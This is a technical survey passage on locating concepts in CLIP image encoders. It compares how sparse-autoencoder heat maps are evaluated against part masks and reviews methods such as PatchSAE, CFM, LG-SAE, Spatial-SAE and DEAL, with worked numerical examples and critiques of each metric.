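The score is the impurity averaged over images and then over features. A feature that is active only on the head has an impurity of 0, and a feature whose activation is split equally between head and body has an impurity of 0.69. The background counts as one more label, so a feature that is active only on the background also gets a perfect 0, whatever it responds to there.

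Wittenmayer and colleagues adapted these measures from *Escaping Plato's Cave* (Pham, Schiele and colleagues, 2025), which measured overlap and impurity in a similar way but consistency quite differently. To measure consistency, it projected each heat map onto a 3D model of the object and compared the results across images. This can reveal that a concept switches between a bicycle's front and rear wheels, which 2D masks with a single label for "wheel" can't. But it requires a 3D model and the camera's position, so it would be hard to apply to birds.

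Pham and colleagues' results show why one measure isn't enough. Of the ten models they compared on another set of part masks, the one with the lowest impurity also had the lowest IoU, at 0.06. This can happen when a model marks only a small spot inside a wing, because the spot is pure but covers little of the wing.

Locality also depends on dictionary size. When Wittenmayer and colleagues increased theirs from about 4,000 to 16,000 features, locality rose slightly on both datasets, while the C² score, a consistency measure that needs no masks (explained below), fell from 0.488 to 0.418. The locality formula takes a maximum over features, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain a good match, so locality is a poor basis for comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

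### Parts smaller than a patch

A ViT-B/32 encoder divides a 224-pixel image into 7 × 7 patches, each of 32 × 32 = 1,024 pixels. Suppose a beak covers 300 pixels and lies entirely inside one patch. The best mask made of whole patches is that single patch, and its IoU is

$$\frac{300}{1024}\approx 0.29$$

If the beak instead lies where four patches meet, with 75 pixels in each, the best mask consists of all four, and its IoU is $300/4096\approx0.07$. Moving the camera slightly can therefore reduce the highest possible IoU by three quarters without any change to the model.

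Smaller patches raise the limit. ViT-B/16 has patches of 256 pixels, so if the same 300-pixel beak is split evenly between two of them, the limit is $300/512\approx0.59$. *ConceptScope* used an encoder with 16 × 16 patches and still attributes its weaker results on small objects to the coarse grid.

Researchers often interpolate between patches to get a smoother map. A threshold can then select an area smaller than a patch, but the interpolation adds no information about the beak's outline, so a good fit is partly luck. Wittenmayer and colleagues also widen the true masks slightly. If this adds one pixel on every side, a 30 × 10 beak grows from 300 to 384 pixels, and the limit for a single large patch rises from 0.29 to 0.38.

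An mIoU for small parts is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the highest score the patch grid allows. Li and colleagues scored between 10% and 16% on CUB-Part with a ViT-B/32, but for some beaks even a perfect choice of patches would score lower than that. Larger parts have higher limits, so the grid probably only partly explains why the scores are so low.

### Revealing the image step by step

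The insertion curve needs no masks. Li and colleagues start with a blurred version of the image and restore the original pixels in order of their importance in the heat map. At each step, they record the model's score for the concept. The area under the curve is large if the first pixels restored are enough to raise the score.

Suppose the score for "yellow beak" is 0.1 for the blurred eagle and 0.8 for the sharp one, and the experiment reveals the image in four steps. A map that ranks the beak first might give scores of 0.1, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, which average 0.64. A map that ranks it last might give 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, which average 0.32.

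Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, compared two ways of locating a feature in CLIP. One ranks patches by how active the feature is on them. The other traces the activation back through the network to the input patches that caused it. In an insertion test, which adds the chosen patches to a blank image, the patches found by tracing restored the feature's activation much better.

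A feature can be most active away from the evidence for it because self-attention mixes information between patches. One feature, which Han and colleagues call "despair", was most active on a patch of bare floor, although the evidence for it was spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. They inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand, a judgement they acknowledge is subjective, and found that such mismatches were rare in the early layers but affected about 14% of features in layer 22. For these features, an activation map would do badly on any mask test even if the feature responds to the right thing.

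The insertion curve measures whether a map identifies the image regions the model relies on, which may not contain the concept. If CLIP recognises "yellow beak" mainly from the eagle's white head, a map of the head gets a high insertion score because it shows what the model uses, but a low IoU because it misses the beak.

A more serious weakness is that models rarely see partly revealed images in training. A few sharp squares on a blank background may change the score because of their edges or odd arrangement. Li and colleagues chose a blurred background to reduce this problem, but blurring preserves some colour, so a blurred eagle still has a yellow smudge where the beak is. When the concept is itself a colour, the score may already be high before any pixels are revealed, which leaves little for the test to measure.

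### Consistency without masks

Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, found features that no mask in PartImageNet fits. One responded to ships' masts, which the dataset doesn't label, and another to the white blaze on a dog's face, which is only part of a labelled region. Their C² score therefore compares the highlighted regions with each other. DINOv2 supplies a vector $\mathbf{h}_{I,p}$ for every pixel $p$ of image $I$, after another network has increased the resolution. The heat map, scaled so that its values $a_{I,p}$ add up to 1, determines how much each pixel counts:

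$$\mathbf{e}_I=\sum_p a_{I,p}\,\mathbf{h}_{I,p},\qquad \text{consistency}=\sum_{I\neq J}s_I\,s_J\cos(\mathbf{e}_I,\mathbf{e}_J)$$

The weights $s_I$ are the feature's activations on the images, scaled to sum to 1. Consistency is high when the map covers the beak in every photograph, because the vectors $\mathbf{e}_I$ are then similar, and low when it covers a beak in one photograph and water in the next. Unlike the monosemanticity score, this measure compares regions rather than whole images, so a feature for helmets can score well even if the people wearing them are playing different sports.

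The C² score is the average consistency of all features minus the consistency of a random concept with random maps. This correction matters for methods that look for concepts within one category at a time. The random concept's consistency was 0.0005 on ImageNet as a whole but averaged 0.40 within single categories, because images in the same category look alike whichever region the map highlights.

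Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared the scores with 38 people's ratings of how interpretable the features were. The rank correlation was positive for all 38 people, above 0.4 for 33 and above 0.7 for 20. This is encouraging, although they designed the study to compare methods, not to test the score.

The C² score can't detect a map that is consistently wrong. A feature named "beak" whose map always covers the wing scores as high as a correctly named wing feature. The score also depends on what DINOv2 treats as similar, so it probably undervalues colours, as the monosemanticity score does.

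### What a good map leaves open

Colours and textures are hard to test because they cover the same region as the part that has them. A perfect map for "yellow beak" is identical to a perfect map for "beak", so comparing the map with a beak mask can't show whether the model detected the colour. A map for "yellow" should also include an eagle's yellow feet, but that comparison would count them as an error. A better test would be to change the beak's colour in the image and check whether the map changes.

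Even for parts, annotators may divide an object differently from the model. Pham and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned "wheel" when the dataset labels the rim and the tyre separately. If the activation is divided equally between the two, the impurity is 0.69, as bad as for a feature that mixes a bird's head with its body.

More detailed masks would help, but they are expensive. Fernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues tested whether text-generating models could at least name regions that someone had already outlined. In a trial on 500 photographs, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL chose from a list of allowed names and named 51% of the parts correctly, or 44% when the researchers didn't enlarge the cropped regions. Larger models would probably do better, but at this accuracy the labels would be too unreliable to serve as ground truth.

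Another approach is to change a feature and look at the result. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) shifts the patch embeddings along a feature's direction and turns them back into an image. The visible change in the image is evidence of what the feature represents, not just where it is active.

A correct map also doesn't prove that the concept affected the model's output. CLIP could locate the beak perfectly and still classify the bird by its wings. Benou and Riklin Raviv tested for such an effect by reducing a feature's activation inside the true mask of a part and measuring how much the probability of the predicted category fell. The average drop was 16.7% for snake bodies. Suppressing the same features outside their masks had much less effect, and suppressing random features had almost none.

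The comparison with random features is good evidence that the chosen ones matter. The comparison between removing activation inside and outside the mask is weaker evidence, because a well-located feature has little activation outside its mask to remove. The researchers trained the classifier in this experiment on the autoencoder's features, so the result doesn't show that CLIP itself relies on them.

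## How is a discovered concept located in an image?

An autoencoder trained on image-level embeddings can detect a yellow beak in a photograph but can't show where it is. Gandelsman and colleagues' decomposition of CLIP can produce a heat map for any phrase, but someone has to supply the phrase. To locate features that have no names yet, many recent methods train the autoencoder on patch tokens instead. Each patch then has its own activation for every feature, and a feature's activations across the patch grid form its heat map.

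### Reading activations patch by patch

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) developed such an autoencoder for CLIP, called PatchSAE, in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*. Its features represent shapes, colours and kinds of object. They used it to study adaptation, in which researchers adjust CLIP to a particular task by learning better prompts. Concepts that CLIP had before the adjustment could explain most of the improvement.

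CLIP's final patch tokens match category names poorly, but this matters less for a sparse autoencoder, which learns its own directions. It only requires that patches with the same content have similar vectors, whether or not those vectors resemble any text. The mismatch becomes a problem again when researchers name the features.

*ConceptScope* used ADE20K to test heat maps read in this way from a large CLIP model. The area under the precision-recall curve averaged 0.399 over 150 categories and varied by only about 0.002 between autoencoders trained with different random seeds. Attention maps, which show where a model attends in the image when it processes the category name, scored 0.302 for LLaVA-NeXT and 0.098 for BLIP-2, both text-generating models.

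The comparison somewhat favours the autoencoder. Labelled masks determined which of its features to use for each category, while the text-generating models got only the category's name. Averaging attention over all layers is also a crude way to obtain a map from the text-generating models. But the autoencoder maps all its features in a single pass, whereas the other two models need a separate pass for each category.

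Even coarse maps can help separate concepts that define a category from those that merely accompany it. To do this, *ConceptScope* measures CLIP's similarity between the category name and the whole image, the image with the feature's region hidden, and that region alone. Suppose a photograph of a sea turtle on a beach has a similarity of 0.30, which falls to 0.20 with the shell hidden and is 0.27 for the shell alone. The score for "shell" is the average of 0.30/0.20 and 0.27/0.30, or 1.2. If the similarity is 0.29 with the beach hidden and 0.15 for the beach alone, "beach" scores about 0.77. "Shell" would then count as part of what makes the image a turtle, and "beach" as context. A classifier could learn to rely on the beach, because about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and only 15% are underwater.

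### Smoothing the patches first

Heat maps from single patches are often noisy. Wittenmayer and colleagues reduce the noise before training the autoencoder. Their system, CFM, starts from the value vectors in CLIP's last attention layer, which hold the content the class token can draw from each patch. It then replaces each patch's vector with a weighted average of the vectors from patches that have similar features in DINO, an encoder trained on images alone. If three patches on an eagle's head have vectors close to "head" and a fourth is closer to "snow", averaging moves the fourth towards the others. A small network learns to predict DINO's similarities from CLIP's own patch tokens, so DINO isn't needed after training.

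The next step uses a Matryoshka autoencoder with 8,192 features in six nested groups. On average, 12 features are active on each patch. Wittenmayer and colleagues trained the autoencoder on about two billion patches from captioned web images, without using the captions.

CFM then looks for general features that cover more specific ones. For features $i$ and $j$, it computes

$$C_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{p\,:\,i,j\text{ active}}a_{jp}}{\sum_{p\,:\,j\text{ active}}a_{jp}}$$

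Here $a_{jp}$ is the activation of feature $j$ on patch $p$. $C_{ij}$ is the share of feature $j$'s activation that falls on patches where feature $i$ is also active. If $C_{ij}$ is at least 0.75, $i$ becomes a parent of $j$. Wittenmayer and colleagues chose this threshold by inspecting the resulting hierarchies.

Suppose "beak" is active on three patches, with strengths 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and "head" is active on the first two. Then $C_{\text{head, beak}}=1.4/1.6\approx0.88$, so "head" is a parent of "beak". If "head" has a total activation of 7 over ten patches and only 1.5 of it falls on the two shared patches, the reverse value is $1.5/7\approx0.21$, so "beak" isn't a parent of "head".

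Counting within patches avoids some false links. Most photographs of cows also show a field, so image-level activations could make "field" a parent of "cow". The two concepts usually occupy different patches, so CFM wouldn't link them. But CFM can link a part to its object only if the object's feature is active on the part. If the map for "car" has holes where the wheels are, "car" won't be a parent of "wheel".

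### Naming a feature with its parents

The links also help with names. Later features in a Matryoshka autoencoder only add what earlier ones miss, so their directions can be far from any sensible word. One CFM feature responds to baked potatoes, but the word closest to its direction is "Inspiron", a brand of laptop. CFM therefore adds the directions of the parents before looking for a name:

$$\text{name}(j)=\arg\max_v\;\cos\Big(\mathbf{d}_j+\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{parents}(j)}\mathbf{d}_i+\mathbf{b},\;\mathbf{t}_v\Big)$$

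The vector $\mathbf{b}$ is the autoencoder's bias and $\mathbf{t}_v$ is the text embedding of word $v$. In practice, the sum also weights each direction by how strongly its feature is typically active. Adding the direction for "potatoes" changes the feature's name to "baked potato".

Wittenmayer and colleagues tested the names by asking GPT-5 mini whether the ten strongest concepts for each photograph were present in it, and compared the result with that for names chosen at random from the same dictionary. CFM's names were right 42.8 percentage points more often than random ones, compared with 26.2 for Zaigrajew and colleagues' autoencoder and 20.4 for Rao and colleagues'. Some CFM names were still wrong, especially for textures and shapes with no common word, one of which was named "pigs knuckles".

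A method can locate a concept accurately and still give it the wrong name. Benou and Riklin Raviv tested their patch-level naming method on the 40 parts in PartImageNet, using the true outline of each part to rule out location errors. With 51 names to choose from, the method named 18 parts correctly and gave the name of the whole object for 8. CLIP-Dissect, which compares words with whole images, named 15 correctly and gave the name of the whole object for 11.

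### Connecting parts to the whole image

CFM's features all describe patches, but some concepts belong to the image as a whole. "Street", for instance, depends on cars, pavements and pedestrians together. Benou and Riklin Raviv's LG-SAE, published in November 2026, trains one autoencoder on CLIP's image-level embedding and another on its patch tokens, and then learns which patch-level features make up each image-level feature:

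$$\tilde{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{image}}=\text{ReLU}\big(B\,\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{patch}}+\mathbf{c}\big)$$

The vector $\bar{\mathbf{z}}_{\text{patch}}$ holds each patch-level feature's average activation over the image, and $\mathbf{c}$ is a bias. The matrix $B$, called the bridge, has no negative entries and is more than 99% zeros. Suppose the row of $B$ for "bird" has 0.5 for "beak", 0.4 for "wing" and zeros elsewhere. If the average activations are 0.2 for "beak" and 0.6 for "wing" and the bias is zero, the predicted activation of "bird" is $0.5\times0.2+0.4\times0.6=0.34$. The heat maps of "beak" and "wing" then show where the evidence for "bird" is.

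Training has three stages. First, the two autoencoders learn separately. The bridge then learns to predict the image-level activations well enough to rebuild the image-level embedding. The last stage alternates between training the patch-level autoencoder and training the bridge. This adjusts the patch-level features to combine more easily into image-level ones.

To test the links, Benou and Riklin Raviv used PartImageNet's 11 broad categories and their 40 parts. They picked the image-level feature that best matched each category and the patch-level feature that best matched each part. The question was whether the bridge would link each part to its own category and no other. As a comparison, they built links from co-occurrence, much as CFM does, and from a form of mutual information:

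| Method | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.923 | 0.300 | 0.453 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.833 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| Learned bridge | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.893 |

With BatchTopK autoencoders, co-occurrence found 25 of the 40 true links and added 5 false ones, while the bridge found about 36 and added about 4. With TopK autoencoders, the bridge's advantage was smaller, at 0.751 against 0.697.

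The last training stage accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, the bridge's recall was only 0.675, close to that of co-occurrence. The good result therefore depends more on changing the features to fit the links than on a better way of reading links from fixed features. Some of the structure may come from the assumption that a whole is a weighted sum of its parts, rather than from CLIP. Recall also fell to 0.225 when the researchers combined patches using each feature's maximum activation instead of its average.

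The test covers 440 possible links, while the full matrix has nearly 17 million entries, about 84,000 of them nonzero. In a user study, 32 people judged ten links from the bridge and ten from co-occurrence, and rated the bridge's links valid more often. This result is encouraging, but the sample of links is tiny.

### How well the maps fit labelled regions

Both research groups scored their heat maps with the measures already described. Locality is the best overlap between any feature and a labelled region. Consistency requires the same feature to fit in every image. Impurity is high when a feature's activation spreads over several labels. In the table below, SALF-CBM is an earlier method by Benou and Riklin Raviv that uses a predefined list of concepts.

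| Measure | Test images | SALF-CBM | PatchSAE | CFM | LG-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locality | PartImageNet | 16.4% | 32.2% | 44.3% | 49.1% |
| Locality | COCO-Stuff | 19.5% | 34.6% | 44.5% | 50.7% |
| Consistency | PartImageNet | 9.9% | 13.1% | 15.3% | 21.8% |
| Consistency | COCO-Stuff | 6.7% | 12.7% | 13.1% | 21.1% |
| Impurity (lower is better) | PartImageNet | 0.841 | 0.353 | 0.333 | 0.206 |
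| Impurity (lower is better) | COCO-Stuff | 1.143 | 0.663 | 0.539 | 0.406 |

LG-SAE is best on all three measures, and its lead over CFM is several times larger than the variation between its training runs. LG-SAE was trained on images from ImageNet, which is also the source of PartImageNet's photographs, while CFM was trained on images from the web. This difference in training images probably doesn't explain LG-SAE's lead, because CFM scored almost the same on PartImageNet when Wittenmayer and colleagues trained it on ImageNet.

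Consistency is much lower than locality for every method. In a typical image, some LG-SAE feature overlaps the labelled region with an IoU of about 0.5, but the best single feature for that label averages only about 0.2 across images. Finding beaks in a large collection requires one feature that works throughout, so consistency is the more relevant measure for that task.

CFM's smoothing improves consistency but not locality. When Wittenmayer and colleagues removed it, locality on PartImageNet hardly changed (from 43.4% to 43.2%), while consistency fell from 15.4% to 11.8%. Impurity also fell, from 0.338 to 0.219, perhaps because averaging similar patches spreads a feature from the head into the body. Whether to smooth therefore depends on whether it matters more to have the same feature in every image or a map that stays inside one part. Smoothing also helped separate whole objects and regions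 by name, raising the average mIoU over eight tests from 28.3% to 41.4%.

The number of active features also affects the scores. On PartImageNet, increasing the average from 6 to 128 per patch raised locality from 39.9% to 50.2% and lowered consistency from 16.0% to 13.1%. As with a larger dictionary, part of the gain in locality may be chance. CFM and LG-SAE both used 12 active features, so their comparison is fair in this respect.

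In CFM's user study, participants saw five images for each feature, with the active regions marked, and rated how consistent the marked content was. The study included 908 features and 92 random sets of images as controls. Participants rated more than half of the features as mostly or completely consistent. Wittenmayer and colleagues excluded anyone who gave a random set a high score, a sensible check on attention. The study didn't include features from other methods, so it can't show whether CFM's maps are easier to understand than PatchSAE's.

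People also rated most of CFM's parent-child pairs as mostly or fully related. It is less certain that the links point in the right direction. GPT-5.5 examined 1,000 pairs and rated both features as consistent in 727. It identified a clear direction in only 376 of these, and that direction matched CFM's in 300. The resulting accuracy of 80% excludes nearly two thirds of the 1,000 pairs.

### Why objects break into pieces

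A heat map can have holes even if the object is easy to see. Mencattini and colleagues attribute this partly to the autoencoder's training loss, which is a sum over separate patches, so shuffling an image's patches does not change it. If an eagle's body covers six patches, a "brown feathers" feature might activate on all six, or on only three while a "dark texture" feature activates on the others. If both solutions reconstruct the patches equally well with the same number of active features, the loss is the same for both, even though only the first keeps the body in one piece.

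Real patches aren't independent. In DINOv2, Mencattini and colleagues found that a patch's neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image do. Their method, Spatial-SAE, published in October 2026, uses this dependence. It splits the activations on patch $i$ into a smooth part $\mathbf{s}_i$, for content that continues across neighbouring patches, and a local part $\mathbf{r}_i$, for edges and small objects. It adds the following penalty to the usual terms for reconstruction and sparsity:

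$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Bigg[\sum_{\{i,j\}}w_{ij}\|\mathbf{s}_i-\mathbf{s}_j\|^2+\kappa\sum_i\|\mathbf{r}_i\|^2-\sum_{\{i,j\}}w_{ij}\|\mathbf{r}_i-\mathbf{r}_j\|^2\Bigg]$$

The sums are over pairs $\{i,j\}$ of neighbouring patches with weights $w_{ij}$, and $\mu$ sets the penalty's strength. The constant $\kappa$ is just large enough to keep the local part's terms nonnegative. The penalty favours similar smooth activations and different local activations in neighbouring patches.

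In an image with only two patches, joined by a weight of 1, $\kappa=2$. If a feature is active with strength 1 on both patches, the bracket is 0 when the feature belongs to the smooth part and $2\times2-0=4$ when it belongs to the local part. If it is active with strength 1 on only one patch, the bracket is 1 in either case. The penalty is therefore low for a smooth feature that covers a whole region and high for a local feature that does so, but it doesn't determine which part a single-patch detail belongs to.

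The encoder computes a patch's smooth activations from the neighbouring patches alone. It then subtracts what these activations explain and encodes the remainder as the local part. An isolated detail such as an eye is hard to predict from the surrounding feathers, so it should mostly end up in the local part.

Mencattini and colleagues first tested Spatial-SAE on artificial data with known concepts, arranged in smooth regions and small spots. They made 300 paired comparisons with an ordinary autoencoder for each of four ways of enforcing sparsity. Spatial-SAE identified the active concepts better in every comparison with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85% of those with plain ReLU. Its reconstruction was worse in every comparison except those with JumpReLU, where it was always better. An advantage in identifying concepts was to be expected, because the data contained the two kinds of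 structure the method is designed to find, although they didn't follow its exact assumptions. The penalty itself, as distinct from the split into two parts, improved the $F_1$ score by at most 6.9 percentage points.

On real photographs from ADE20K, they used DINOv2, which isn't a vision-language model. For each category, they divided the $F_1$ score of the best feature by that of a supervised probe. With a TopK autoencoder, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. They also measured whether patches in the same region have more similar activations than equally distant patches in different regions, and this score rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Both measures also improved with the other three kinds of autoencoder, as did a language model's ratings of the maps.

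The method lost the most reconstruction accuracy on details that change from one patch to the next. The ordinary autoencoder explained more of the variance, by 0.11 for the smoothest content and 0.37 for the finest. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because, in their view, concepts do not lie in the fine detail. That is reasonable for grass, ceilings and staircases, but a beak that fills one or two patches is fine detail of this kind, so the trade-off may be a bad one for small parts. It is also unclear how much the method would help with CLIP.

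### When the active patch isn't the evidence

A smooth, unbroken map can still be in the wrong place, as with the "despair" feature that was most active on a bare floor. To find the evidence a feature actually relies on, Han and colleagues start from its activation on one patch and trace it back through the autoencoder's encoder and then through each layer of CLIP. At each step, they divide the activation among the inputs according to how much each one contributed. This gives every patch of the original image a score.

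This can change what a feature appears to mean. One feature seemed to detect open mouths, but the traced maps showed that it also depended on eyes and a nose, so Han and colleagues interpret it as "roaring face". The mismatches they found in later layers often involved abstract or composite concepts, such as "three" or "knight in armour". It isn't obvious which patch should be active for "three", since no single patch contains all three objects. The few mismatches before layer 9 involved only features that were active on the class token, which has no position in the image.

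Han and colleagues compared four ways of tracing activations and found that a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention worked best. It also gave slightly better maps for features that are active in the right place. But tracing requires a backward pass for each activation, so it is too slow to apply routinely to thousands of features on every image.

An easier test is to shift the image slightly. *Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) takes two crops of the same photograph, offset by one patch both horizontally and vertically, so that they contain identical patches except along the edges. A feature that responds to a beak should stay on the beak, but one that depends on the wider context may move to another patch even though the shared patches are the same.

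Their contextual dependency score measures the size of the jump. For each feature, it uses the five images that activate the feature most strongly:

$$\text{CDS}=\frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\text{EMD}\big(\mathbf{a}_1^{(m)},\,\mathbf{a}_2^{(m)}\big)$$

The maps $\mathbf{a}_1^{(m)}$ and $\mathbf{a}_2^{(m)}$ are the feature's activations on the shared patches of the two crops of image $m$, each scaled to sum to 1. EMD is the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the length of the shared grid's diagonal, which makes scores comparable between models with different grids.

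With CLIP ViT-B/16, each crop has 14 × 14 patches and the two crops share 13 × 13 of them, so $D=13\sqrt2\approx18.4$. If a feature is active only on the beak in both crops, the distance is 0. If its activation moves three patches to the right and four down, the distance is 5, and dividing by $D$ gives 0.27 for that image.

Most features had low scores, but there were also separate groups with high ones. Ro and colleagues set a threshold between them for each model, and found a substantial minority of unstable features in all three:

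| CLIP model | Features | Threshold | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 24,576 | 0.14 | 7,247 (29%) |
| ViT-L/14 | 32,768 | 0.20 | 4,881 (15%) |
| ViT-L/14, 336-pixel images | 32,768 | 0.13 | 10,445 (32%) |

Many of these features are active on outlier tokens, a few patch tokens with unusually long vectors. Earlier research found that outlier tokens tend to appear in plain background areas, and that they lose most information about their own patch and store information about the whole image instead. In ViT-B/16, the unstable features had an average combined activation of 83 on outlier tokens and only 1.7 on other patches. A heat map for such a feature shows where the network stores information, so it might highlight a patch of empty sky for a concept unrelated to the sky.

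Ro and colleagues subtracted each group of features from the patch tokens and trained simple classifiers on what remained. For ViT-B/16, removing the stable features reduced the mIoU on ADE20K from 25.9% to 11.7%, while removing the unstable ones left it at 26.0%. This suggests that the stable features carry the information about which things are where in the image. However, the stable group was more than twice as large, and removing more features would usually lower the mIoU more.

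The unstable features carry useful information. When Ro and colleagues removed the stable features from the model for 336-pixel images and kept the unstable ones, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 80.7% to 82.9%. Information about the whole image can be enough to name the main subject, even if that information appears at an arbitrary place in the patch grid.

A dictionary could have high locality and consistency scores even if a third of its heat maps had no meaningful location, because both measures use only the best-fitting feature for each label. The contextual dependency score could identify many of these maps without any masks. But a low score only means that a feature stays in the same place relative to the image content. A feature that is always active on the water around a duck would also score low, and it would take tracing or a labelled mask to show that the duck is not where the feature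 is active.

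## Can a model be trained to keep its concepts apart?

Most of the methods so far improve how CLIP is interpreted without changing the model, but others change the model itself. DEAL, by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes CLIP so that its heat maps for different concepts stop covering the same region. Two methods from 2026 work on features instead of heat maps. One builds sparsity into CLIP's original training, and the other uses a sparse autoencoder to limit what fine-tuning can change.

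### Heat maps from gradients

DEAL needs a heat map for any phrase, and training must be able to adjust that map. Gradient-based methods meet both requirements. They compute the similarity between an image and a phrase, and then its gradient, which measures how much the similarity would change if each value inside the image encoder rose slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used method of this kind, turns the gradients into a map:

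$$H_i=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,v_{ic}\Big)$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is the value of channel $c$ at position $i$ in one layer, and $w_c$ is that channel's gradient, averaged over all positions. Suppose two channels have weights of 2 and −1 for "yellow beak". A position with values of 0.3 and 0.1 scores 0.5. A position with values of 0.1 and 0.4 scores −0.2, which ReLU sets to zero.

Li and colleagues used Grad-CAM for a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, ResNet-50. For the vision transformer ViT-B/32, they used GAME, which weights the attention between patches by its gradients and combines the results across layers.

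### Pushing the maps apart

GPT-3.5 first lists $K$ visual concepts for each category. The training text for an image combines its category name with these concepts, as in "an image of bald eagle with white head and tail, dark brown body". Nobody has to label the concepts, but every image needs a category label. With L1 distances between maps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}-\lambda\sum_{k\neq j}\big\|g(C_k)-g(C_j)\big\|_1+\gamma\,\Big\|\frac1K\sum_k g(C_k)-g(Y)\Big\|_1$$

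The contrastive term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$ matches each image to its text. The map for concept $C_k$ is $g(C_k)$, and the map for the category name is $g(Y)$. The $\lambda$ term pushes the concept maps apart, and the $\gamma$ term keeps their average close to the category map.

An image with four cells shows why the $\lambda$ term isn't enough. The cells contain the eagle's head, its body, sky and a branch, in that order, and the category map is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, 0)$. The last two columns give the sum of distances between the concept maps, which should be large, and the distance from the category map, which should be small.

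| Map for "white head" | Map for "brown body" | Between concepts | From category |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 |

The top row shows the entangled case, and the second row shows the correct one. In the third row, the maps cover the sky and the branch. These maps are as far apart as the correct ones, so only the category term penalizes them.

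In the bottom row, the maps are swapped, with "white head" covering the body and "brown body" covering the head. Both terms are still as good as they are for the correct maps, so they can't determine which concept belongs to which part. The contrastive term doesn't determine this directly either, because it compares the image with the whole sentence. DEAL has to rely on what CLIP already associates with each phrase, and perhaps on phrases such as "tail" that recur in many categories.

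### What DEAL improved

Li and colleagues introduced two scores that need no masks. Disentanglability is the distance between concept maps on test images, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Localizability is the area under the insertion curve for each concept, also rescaled. For ViT-B/32 on ImageNet, they found:

| Model | Disentanglability | Localizability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.361 | 0.633 | 63.2% |
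| Fine-tuned, image encoder only | 0.207 | 0.617 | 66.4% |
| Fine-tuned, whole model | 0.323 | 0.618 | 68.9% |
| DEAL | 0.397 | 0.673 | 70.8% |
| DEAL without the $\lambda$ term | 0.354 | 0.657 | 60.4% |
| DEAL without the $\gamma$ term | 0.702 | 0.623 | 62.7% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the maps more alike, and DEAL reversed this. But disentanglability is the $\lambda$ term measured on new images, so the improvement shows only that training achieved its direct aim. The model trained without the category term (bottom row) confirms that the score can be misleading, since it had by far the highest disentanglability but lower localizability than the original CLIP.

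The score is also unreliable for comparing encoders. The original ResNet-50 CLIP scored 0.677 on ImageNet, far above DEAL's ViT-B/32, but its maps matched labelled parts less closely than those of the original ViT-B/32. Part of the difference may come from the two ways of drawing the maps.

The masks of object parts provide better evidence, because DEAL never trained on them. These are the mIoU scores:

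| Test | Original CLIP | Fine-tuned, whole model | DEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-Part, ViT-B/32 | 10.49% | 10.24% | 15.69% |
| CUB-Part, ResNet-50 | 6.31% | 6.52% | 12.04% |
| PartImageNet, ViT-B/32 | 8.79% | 7.25% | 12.73% |
| PartImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4.92% | 5.19% | 10.04% |

DEAL improved the fit by about half for ViT-B/32 and roughly doubled it for ResNet-50. Fine-tuning on the same images without DEAL's extra terms made little difference or lowered the score, so those terms must be responsible for the improvement. The maps are still poor, even allowing for the coarse patch grid.

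Results on other datasets were mostly positive too. Average localizability for ViT-B/32 rose from 0.593 to 0.661 across ImageNet and collections of bird, food, pet and satellite images. Disentanglability didn't change on the satellite images.

In a small retrieval test, Li and colleagues mixed five pictures of striped cars into 5,000 ordinary photographs and searched for "a photo of car with stripes". CLIP's top five results included one of them, while DEAL's included all five. A similar search for beakers with long necks found two with CLIP and five with DEAL. CLIP apparently associates stripes with zebras and long necks with giraffes, but two queries only illustrate the problem.

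These gains require more training time. With five concepts per category, one pass through ImageNet took 8 hours and 6 minutes, compared with 4 hours and 6 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Does separating the maps improve accuracy?

DEAL's accuracy on ImageNet is 1.9 percentage points above that of the fully fine-tuned model, which is the fair comparison. Over all five datasets, the gain is 1.1 points for ViT-B/32 and 2.1 for ResNet-50. DEAL's gain over the original CLIP on ImageNet is 7.6 points, but most of it comes simply from training on ImageNet. The figure for CLIP is also copied from earlier work, whereas Li and colleagues classified images by their average similarity to each category's concepts.

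Li and colleagues suggest that separating concepts makes the model rely less on spurious cues, such as the watermarks that some of CLIP's maps highlighted. This is plausible, but their test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so a cue that worked in training would usually still work in testing. It is also puzzling that, in the ablations, using either term alone lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, but using both raised it.

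*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) tests a related idea with ordinary image classifiers, on images chosen so that such cues fail. A language model lists concepts for each category, a segmentation system outlines them, and training moves the classifier's heat map into the combined outline and away from the rest of the image. Because the method merges all the outlines into one mask, training doesn't require the classifier to distinguish one concept from another, such as a beak from a wing.

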